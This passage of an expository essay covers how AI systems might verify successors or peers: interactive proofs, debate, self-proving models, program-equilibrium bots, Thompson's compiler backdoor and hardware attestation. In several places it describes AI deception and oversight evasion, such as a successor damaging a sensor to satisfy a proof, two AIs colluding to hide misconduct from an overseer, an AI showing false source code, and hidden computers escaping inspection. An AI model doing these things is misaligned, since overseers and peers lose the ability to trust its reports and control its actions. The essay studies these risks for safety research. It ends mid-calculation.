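A verifier can check more if it can ask questions as well as read a proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes an interactive proof as an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that has limited time and can make random choices. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability. It is sound if no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability.

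The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, like maps of pipe networks. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Six junctions connected in a ring are not isomorphic to six connected as two separate triangles, although every junction in both networks has two pipes. This is easy to see with six junctions, but with 50 there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible relabellings, and nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast for every pair of large graphs.

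A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. It's less obvious how it could show that no relabelling works. The following protocol does this for two graphs G and H:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says whether the shuffled graph came from G or H.
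4. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover is wrong.

If G and H are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover always gets the answer right. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H. The prover can then do no better than guess, so it survives each round with probability 1/2. It survives 20 rounds with probability

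(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. More intelligence doesn't help a cheating prover, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin. But the coin has to stay secret. A mind that could predict the verifier's random choices, perhaps because it had read the code that generates them, could cheat in every round.

The verifier also learns nothing about how the prover can tell the graphs apart, since it already knew the right answer to each question it asked. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) adds that this holds only if the verifier follows the rules. A verifier that sent a third graph might learn something new from the reply. Later protocols protect the prover against this, which could matter to a peer that wanted to prove a claim without revealing everything it knew.

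Interactive proofs work for much more than graphs. *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts that Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that they exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The protocols turn a calculation into polynomials and test them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If a prover gives a false polynomial of that degree and the verifier tests it at a point picked at random from a million, the verifier will miss the error with a probability of at most 10 in a million.

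In principle, the old water program could use such a protocol to check the successor's claim that its code keeps the reservoirs above 20 per cent in all of a trillion droughts simulated under a particular rainfall model. It could do so without running the simulations, which would be beyond its computing power, but the claim would be only as useful as the rainfall model.

### Debate, and claims that depend on judgement

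Shamir's theorem applies to calculations that the verifier can specify completely. Many claims about good behaviour also depend on human judgement, such as whether residents would accept a plan for rationing. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats a human expert as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the verifier can't inspect. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million such answers and any one of them could reverse it. A single prover could lie about one answer, and the verifier would have to check them all to be sure of catching the lie. So no efficient interactive proof with one prover works for every calculation that uses an oracle.

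Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to get around such difficulties. One AI system defends a claim and another attacks it. If the first claims that a rationing plan is acceptable, the second might object that it leaves a hospital short of water. They argue about the hospital, then about one pipe, until the dispute comes down to a question a human judge can easily answer. With ideal debaters, a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, even if it involves an oracle. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumes the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

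In a debate, it is sometimes easier to lie than to refute a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives an example with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may be infeasible. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which, so the honest debater can't point out the flaw and loses.

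Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the opponent into an estimator, which only has to assign probabilities to the prover's claims. In the example, it gives the original claim a probability close to zero and each of the ten smaller claims a 10 per cent chance of being false. To earn a reward, the prover has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range whose claim is true, where the estimator is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten smaller ones, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so obfuscation gains it very little.

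An honest prover can also lose if its argument is unstable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of changing, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the conclusion is 4-stable. A conclusion that needs all of a thousand claims to be true is less stable, with a ρ of 1,000. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

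If each claim splits into q smaller ones, the corrected theorem's bound on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 when q is two and over a billion when q is ten. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate d levels deep. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which would be a very weak training signal. The estimator's guarantee is also an average over many questions, but the old water program has to decide once whether to hand over the river, and a method that is usually right might still fail on that question.

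Chen and colleagues show that one prover can be enough if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. If the result can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of them, the prover must falsify more than 5 per cent to change it, and the chance that 100 random checks all miss the false answers is then at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on how robust the result is, not on how many answers there are. The full protocol also has to verify that the prover asked the oracle the right questions.

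It is reasonable to require robustness when the answers come from people. The classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a human reviewer may make mistakes. However, many safety claims aren't robust. "The successor never makes a catastrophic decision" is false if one decision in a million is catastrophic, and a random sample of 100 decisions would almost certainly miss it.

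### Models that prove their own answers

*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) describes self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, so even a model trained to deceive has only a small chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. The model's success rate at proving correct answers is only an average over inputs, and when it fails to prove one, the user loses the answer but isn't misled.

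Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such an answer can have a very short proof. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the equation

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

To check that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

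The researchers trained models on records of successful proofs and also developed a method that rewards a model when the verifier accepts its proof. In an early version of the work, a model trained only to give answers was right 99.8 per cent of the time. A model trained on proofs was right 98.8 per cent of the time but could prove only 60.3 per cent of its answers. When the training records also included intermediate steps, the model was right 98.6 per cent of the time and could prove 96.7 per cent. Training a model to prove its answers therefore reduced its accuracy only slightly, at least on a problem where mathematicians already knew what a proof should look like.

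*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) identifies the need for people to write the verifier by hand as a limit of self-proving models, and studies systems that learn to verify instead. A learned verifier might handle claims that nobody can define exactly, but its user would need some reason to trust it.

### "Shares my values" has no precise statement

All these methods check a precisely stated claim, and nobody has yet stated "shares my values" precisely. Melo and colleagues assume a judge that would be such a statement if it existed, and they identify writing it as the main practical difficulty. They also mention arguments that human values may be impossible to express this way because those values contradict each other. Brown and colleagues could define alignment exactly in their driving test, but only relative to a reward function the tester already had.

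The old water program could specify some of its goals by requiring proofs that its successor will never open a sluice past 40 per cent, never plan to let a reservoir fall below 20 per cent and never alter the code that enforces these limits. A successor could meet all these requirements and still supply the factories first and leave the suburbs dry. The old program could add a rule about suburbs, but it can't foresee every harmful plan that a more capable planner might find. Proved limits may still be worth having, because they rule out particular disasters whatever the successor's goals are.

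Even an exact rule may refer to the wrong thing. A program that manages a reservoir can measure the water only through a sensor. A proof that the reading will never fall below 20 per cent would still be valid if the successor damaged the sensor so that it always read 50 per cent. To rule this out, the proof would need assumptions about how the sensor, the water and the successor's actions affect each other, and it would be only as reliable as those assumptions.

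Debate partly avoids the need for a definition, because a person can judge whether a plan is acceptable without being able to say exactly why. The judge answers one small question at a time. But if she would give a bad answer about an unfamiliar situation, even a perfectly conducted debate will lead to that answer.

### Learned networks are hard to analyse

Proof-carrying code works best when the programmer designs the program with a proof in mind. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, and its goals are spread across the billions of parameters that Salib described. A checker can read every parameter and still find no part of the network that corresponds to a goal or a safety limit.

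Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, explain that proofs about complicated calculations are hard to find because a proof has to rule out every coincidence or hidden connection that could change the result. A heuristic estimate, like the one for how many pairs of primes differ by two, is much easier to make but can miss such a connection. For example, a number near a million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime. Treating neighbouring numbers as independent therefore suggests that there are about 5,200 pairs of consecutive numbers below a million that are both prime. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

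A reasonable estimate of how often a network misbehaves could still be wrong because of a connection nobody has noticed, and a dishonest designer might create such a connection deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of hidden behaviour in a learned network.

Researchers who audit real models therefore have to rely on evidence weaker than proof. A mind designing a successor could use a learned network for planning and put a small program between the network and the sluices, with a proof that the program never opens them past 40 per cent, whatever the network outputs. The mind still wouldn't know whether the network would output 5 per cent or 35 in a drought worse than any in its training data, and either setting could leave part of the city without water.

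## Cooperation between minds that can read each other's code

Nobody can yet define "shares my values" precisely enough to prove it, but a mind may not need that proof if it only needs a peer to keep an agreement. Suppose the two cities along the river also pump from the same groundwater. The upstream water program could try to prove that the downstream program will pump no more than an agreed amount this summer. This could be true even if the downstream program gives no weight to the upstream city's interests. But it is difficult to prove because each program's decision may depend on the other's.

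Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Both programs decide once, simultaneously, whether to limit their pumping (cooperate) or pump extra (defect). Each cell lists the upstream program's score first, then its neighbour's.

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Upstream defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The upstream program scores one point more by defecting, whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour is in the same position, so both defect and score 1 each, although they would have scored 2 each if both had cooperated. The game has only one round, so neither can retaliate.

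This reasoning assumes that neither program can see how the other decides. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by submitting a different program.

One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and score 2 each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program defects, so neither has a reason to switch. But Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy ends the cooperation, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. For the same reason, two cities that hired different programmers would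 almost certainly defect against each other.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) bases cooperation on what the other program does instead of how its code is written. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, which the paper calls being unexploitable.

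It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that Löb's theorem settles the question. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the two programs' code, PA can prove □B → A and □A → B.
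2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately. So □(A ∧ B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Combining these steps gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A ∧ B.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too.

The same theorem kept the old water program from approving its successor, because the program needed "if this is provable, then it is true" for claims it hadn't proved. The FairBots are built so that this conditional holds for one particular claim, and the claim then follows from the theorem.

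The FairBots don't have to be copies. The proof still works if they are written in different programming languages, and even if they use different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common. It also doesn't depend on either program's goals, so the upstream program could reach agreement this way with a neighbour that valued only golf courses.

FairBot has one weakness as a player. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and scores 2 where it could have scored 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

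- The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but PA can't prove it. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the false claim that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't rule that out without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. With this addition, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, and no program can exploit it.

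Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this general type must consider how the other program treats a third party to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. They also looked for a program that would be best against all others, but found obstacles to several natural definitions of "best."

### Proofs that have to be short

FairBot may search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let P[k] be a statement that mentions k. If the system can prove that

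□ₖP[k] → P[k]

for every k above some number, then it can prove P[k] for every sufficiently large k.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies this to a limited FairBot called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches all proofs of up to k characters. If a proof that two DUPOCs cooperate fits within the limit, each will find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds. For large enough k, they do cooperate.

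The program's search for a proof succeeds and it cooperates, which few people expect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect. Their usual reason was that one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. Löb's proof avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to its own provability, so it doesn't have to work through each layer.

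Finding the proof could still take far too long. The time needed to search every string in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order, so if both programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. They listed as an open problem whether two DUPOCs with a practical search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

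PrudentBot's search is harder to limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a version with a limited search but leaves open whether two such bots cooperate. To cooperate, each would need a short proof that some other search of similar length will fail, and nobody knows whether such proofs can be short enough.

A result called Payor's lemma, after James Payor, may offer a simpler route to cooperation. It states that if a system proves

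□(□P → P) → P,

then it proves P. The proof needs no sentence that refers to itself:

1. P implies "if P is provable, then P", whatever P is. So if P is provable, that conditional is provable too: □P → □(□P → P).
2. Together with the premise, this gives □P → P.
3. The system has now proved □P → P, so it can also prove □(□P → P).
4. The premise then gives P.

To use the lemma, let E be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it can prove □E → E. Two such programs satisfy the lemma's premise for E, so both cooperate. With unlimited searches, this rule is equivalent to requiring a proof of E, because by Löb's theorem □E → E is provable exactly when E is. The rule may have an advantage for limited minds, because Payor's proof, unlike Löb's, doesn't rely on positive introspection, which here means that the system can prove □P → □□P even for a P that it hasn't proved. An agent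 with uncertain beliefs about its own beliefs might not satisfy this principle. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski hopes that Payor's lemma will make this kind of cooperation more robust.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if two programs simulate each other, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

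When two of these programs meet, every simulation in the chain has a chance ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs deep on average, and about one chain in twenty is more than 58 deep. The last program always cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on back to the top, so both players always cooperate.

The randomness makes the program slightly exploitable. With the scores above, a player who always defects against it can expect

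0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10,

which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection but much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A smaller ε reduces the loss and lengthens the chain. At 0.01 the average depth is 100.

This method needs no formal logic, but the upstream program would have to run its neighbour's code, perhaps many times. If the neighbour is much more capable, the upstream program may be unable to run that code even once, for the same reason that it couldn't simulate its successor.

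### Small changes in design

Critch and colleagues compare DUPOC with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs with large enough search limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the limited form of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it.

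CUPOD's behaviour also depends on its search limit. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion, it finds a proof and defects. So letting two CUPODs search longer for proofs about each other could end their cooperation.

Critch and colleagues couldn't prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcome for one formal system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in that system gives another valid proof of the same length. CUPOD is DUPOC with the two actions swapped, so when they meet they must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A designer who chose CUPOD to be generous would have a program that loses to DUPOC and fails to cooperate with other CUPODs.

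Experts can get these outcomes wrong too. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Critch and colleagues gave its encounter with CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, once its search limit is large enough. If DIMCID defects, the conditional it tries to prove is automatically true, because its "if" part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore quickly lead to a proof of the conditional, which would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID does defect.

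Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Designers of real agents would probably need similar help, because intuition is unreliable even for five-line programs.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried such games with language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first tested whether models could predict what a program would do from its code. They used 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time after they replaced all names with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

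These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. But being wrong about one program in eight falls far short of proof, and the task was easier than FairBot's, which is to determine how a program will treat FairBot itself. The models only had to predict how a program would treat a fixed, simple player.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. A match had ten stages of ten rounds each, and before each new stage an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't score much more than they did. Cooperative agents lost some points to the other types, but not many.

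The researchers then used the scores to model a population in which successful types become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over completely.

The experiment gives only weak support for the theory of program equilibrium. The games were repeated, so agents could reward and punish each other for earlier moves without reading any code. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they could use the history of play instead.

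*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with plain English. Nine short documents each describe a strategy for deciding whether to share a sum of money with another player or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides whether the first player's strategy implies sharing. The winning strategy, Mirror, shared with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always shared finished second from last, and the one that never shared finished last because only the strategy that always shared would share with it.

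Mirror's rule doesn't settle what two Mirrors should do, because both sharing and both keeping would satisfy it. FairBot's rule seems to have the same ambiguity, but Löb's theorem removes it. In Glass's tournament, the language model's output was that the two Mirrors would share, and another model might give a different result. The scoring also favoured cooperation, because receiving a share raised a player's score by about five times as much as giving one lowered it, compared with twice as much in the table above. The tournament had only nine strategies and one author, so its result is suggestive at best.

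An earlier contest shows how hard it is to use an opponent's code. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament that was open to any program and let each one read its opponents' code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

### How far the result reaches

A proof that the neighbour will cooperate covers only the action the game defines. If cooperating means limiting the pumps this summer, the neighbour can keep the agreement and still dump waste in the river or plan to take over next year. The upstream program would need a separate proof for each of these, and could get one only for harms it had identified. The theory also becomes harder with more options. Critch and colleagues added one further action, more tempting and more harmful than defection, and left the design of a suitable program as an open problem.

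Being readable also has risks. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot's code shows that it will never retaliate. A more careful program can have a similar weakness in bargaining. If the upstream program always accepts any deal that is better for it than no agreement, a neighbour that reads its code can commit to refusing anything less than 95 per cent of the groundwater, and the upstream program will accept the remaining 5. Demski notes that where cooperative equilibria exist, almost any other outcome can usually be an equilibrium too, including ones in which nobody gets what they want.

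Cooperation between two programs can also harm someone else. If one AI system has the job of reporting another's misconduct, the two might cooperate by keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues had this kind of collusion in mind when they studied how much programs need to know about each other. They gave each of eight simple programs only partial information about which of the others it was facing. In one series of runs, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure they were facing a program they would cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it.

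The exact threshold depends on the eight programs and on the answer to the open question about proof lengths, but the result suggests that cooperation may not require complete transparency, and that an overseer who wants to prevent collusion might have to keep systems quite ignorant of each other.

The most serious doubt is whether a superintelligence would have code that anyone could reason about. Joey Marcellino objects in a forum post that its "source code" will probably be a neural network, which formal methods can't easily handle. Someone replies that this may not remain true of minds that have improved themselves many times. Critch and colleagues partly support this reply. Their theorems need agents that can reason about computation, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they use. They argue that these abilities would make any general reasoner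 more powerful.

But a neural network might be very good at proving theorems about other programs even if it is impossible to prove anything useful about the network itself. DUPOC cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify within its search limit, so a mind with tangled code would miss out on the gains from cooperation even if it fully intended to cooperate. In a population with many DUPOCs, such a mind might benefit from making its code easier to verify.

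A mind might not have to make all of itself readable. The neighbour could keep its neural network for planning and let a short program control the pumps. That program would limit pumping if it could prove that the upstream program's controller will do the same. Each side would then have to prove something only about a short program, however complicated the mind behind it. This works only if the network can't bypass the controller or replace it after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, program equilibria lead only to outcomes that were already stable when neither could read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect.

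## Whether the code a peer shows is the code it runs

The theorems about cooperation between readable programs assume that each player runs the program it displays. In *Proof of Collusion*, a contributor named Nisan describes the simplest way to cheat. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if the other side does, and presents it as its own source code. The other AI reads the program and cooperates, but the first AI defects.

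The downstream water program could also cheat less directly by running the agreed pump controller on its main computer while keeping its old version on a machine in another building. Or, on the day of the inspection, it could run exactly the code it showed, then replace it a week later.

After the hacker George Hotz debated Yudkowsky on AI risk, people argued about whether superintelligences could prove anything to each other by sharing code. One side held that they couldn't, because an AI with access to a known model's parameters could claim to be a copy of that model and answer every question about them without being one. It would also have a reason to hide its real code, which might reveal weaknesses that a rival could attack. The other side replied that the minds could keep their own code secret and each submit a short negotiating program to a closed arena, which would announce only the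 agreement the two programs reached. This protects their secrets, but it doesn't explain why either mind would keep to the agreement.

Still, a mind can look for physical evidence of which program a machine is running. The upstream program could attach instruments to its neighbour's processor, copy the neighbour's memory and work out what the code does. The neighbour would have to agree to this and run on hardware small enough to inspect. The upstream program would also have to trust its instruments, which contain software of their own.

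### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how badly such trust can go wrong. He built up an attack in three steps, using a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs.

1. A programmer can write a program that prints its own text. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.
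2. A compiler that compiles itself can know things that its source code doesn't contain. In the language C, for example, \v stands for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. A programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already knows what \v means. Every later compiler inherits the number, although it no longer appears in the source.
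3. Thompson added code that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password. He added more code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both additions. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete the additions from the source. The clean source then produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

Someone could read the source of both programs line by line and find nothing wrong. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. He added that an attacker could use the same method on other tools or on a processor's microcode, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels.

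*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) reproduces the attack with Thompson's original code from 1975, which is 99 lines long plus a 20-line script. Thompson had arranged for another group to copy the compromised compiler, and the group noticed a problem only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. By Thompson's account, they broke the backdoor without finding out what it was.

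There is now a defence. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, describes how to check a suspect compiler with a second one. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was compiled from its own source, the check works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
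3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The program from the first step will have different machine code from the suspect, because a different compiler made it. But if both follow the source, they should behave the same way and produce identical output when they compile the same text. A backdoor in the suspect compiler would make the outputs differ unless the second compiler inserted the same one. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and one he had deliberately corrupted.

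Thompson's conclusion was therefore a little too strong. A verifier doesn't have to write everything itself if it can find several tools that are unlikely to share a flaw. The second compiler can be slow and primitive. The verifier can also choose it after the attack, so the attacker can't easily prepare for it. Passing the test shows only that the source matches the machine code, and somebody still has to decide whether the source is safe.

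Hardware is harder to check than software. Wheeler cites a 2016 University of Michigan demonstration of a malicious circuit that a single employee at a chip factory could add to a processor. The circuit could be as small as one logic gate and would stay inactive until it received an unlikely sequence of signals. X-ray methods may eventually map a whole chip without damaging it, but comparing two chips is still much harder than comparing two files.

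### Attestation

The upstream program can use its own tools to compile the source its neighbour shows, and be fairly sure of the result. But this doesn't show whether the neighbour's computer is running the compiled program. Attestation is meant to show that, by providing evidence from hardware that a particular program is running on a particular machine.

1. The maker of a chip puts a secret signing key inside it and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Software on the machine can ask the chip to sign something but can't read the secret key.
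2. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same one. The chip combines the hashes into a record:

   new record = H(old record, H(next program)),

   where H is the hash function. Software can add to the record but can't erase an earlier entry without restarting the machine.
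3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the neighbour can't replay an old reply.
4. The chip signs the record together with the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate. It also calculates what the record should be if the machine had loaded the agreed programs, and compares the two.

If everything matches, this shows that a chip holding a certified key recorded the agreed programs being loaded. It doesn't show whether those programs are safe. It may not even show that they are still unchanged, because an intruder can use a flaw in a program to alter it while it runs. A mind that learns or modifies itself will also change after it starts, and the hash will still describe the original version. The agreed program could reject any update it hasn't added to the record, but then the upstream program would have to evaluate each new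 version.

The evidence also depends on whoever made the chip. A dishonest maker could keep a copy of the secret key and sign a record of programs that no machine had loaded. If the downstream program designs its own chips, its attestation is no better evidence than its own claim about what it runs. An honest maker can also make mistakes. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, could extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and anyone with such a key could forge reports. *Proof of Collusion* suggests combining secure hardware with audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about chip designs. The upstream program would then have to either trust the auditors as well or send its own.

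Timing offers some evidence without a maker's key. Suppose the upstream program writes a puzzle that takes exactly 10 seconds on a certain processor, and the fastest known simulation of that processor would need 20. If the answer comes back in 10.5 seconds, the neighbour probably ran the puzzle on the real hardware. But it might instead have a doctored chip or a faster method of simulation that the upstream program hasn't thought of, which is a serious possibility when the neighbour is a superintelligence.

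None of these methods can show that the neighbour has no other computers. Suppose its known machines can do 100 units of work a second and the agreed program uses 70. The upstream program could demand that the neighbour spend the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This would leave those machines no capacity for secret plans, if the estimate of 100 is right and the puzzles use all 30 units. If the neighbour can solve them with 10, it has 20 to spare. If they do use all 30, it has no spare capacity in an emergency, so it might accept such terms only for a short negotiation or from a much stronger party.

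Hidden computers matter less when the agreement is about something both sides can count. If the downstream city has twelve pumps and an attested controller runs all of them, a program on a hidden computer can't pump any water without getting past the controller or building another pump. The upstream program could look for an extra pump by measuring the groundwater. Neither side has anything similar to count when the agreement is never to plan an attack.

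### Building a new agent together

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) proposed a way to avoid inspecting a peer's existing mind. Two AIs build a third that will maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They only have to check the new AI as they build it, which Dai thought would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

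Dai compared the choice to that of two companies that can trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this work, but the owners then have to keep watching the people who run the combined company. AIs that merged would not need this oversight, because the new AI would want what they had agreed it should want. He concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top.

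A small game shows why neither side has a reason to back out. Suppose a neutral workshop builds one machine for each different program it receives, so identical programs share a machine, and each city can hand its pumps over to a machine. Both water programs submit the same text: "limit pumping if both cities have handed over their pumps to this machine, and otherwise pump extra." With the scores from the prisoner's dilemma above, both get 2. If the downstream program submits something else or keeps its pumps, the upstream city's machine pumps extra, and the downstream program gets at most 1. The game assumes an honest workshop, which in practice requires a building site that both sides can watch.

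To see what merging could be worth, suppose the two programs would otherwise fight over the river. The upstream program has a 60 per cent chance of winning and its neighbour 40 per cent. Fighting would damage the dams, so the winner would score 80 out of 100 and the loser nothing. The upstream program can then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from a conflict, and its neighbour 0.4 × 80 = 32. Instead they build an agent that maximises

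0.6U + 0.4D,

where U and D are the upstream and downstream utility functions. The agent can choose from four plans.

| Plan | U | D | 0.6U + 0.4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All water to the upstream city | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Upstream city has priority | 85 | 55 | 73 |
| Equal priority | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| All water to the downstream city | 0 | 100 | 40 |

It gives the upstream city priority. The upstream program scores 85 instead of 48, and its neighbour scores 55 instead of 32. Both gain because the dams survive and because the first share of the water is worth more to each city than the last.

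Without that second condition, a weighted sum can go badly wrong. Suppose each per cent of the water is worth one point to whichever city gets it. If the upstream city gets x per cent, the sum is

0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x,

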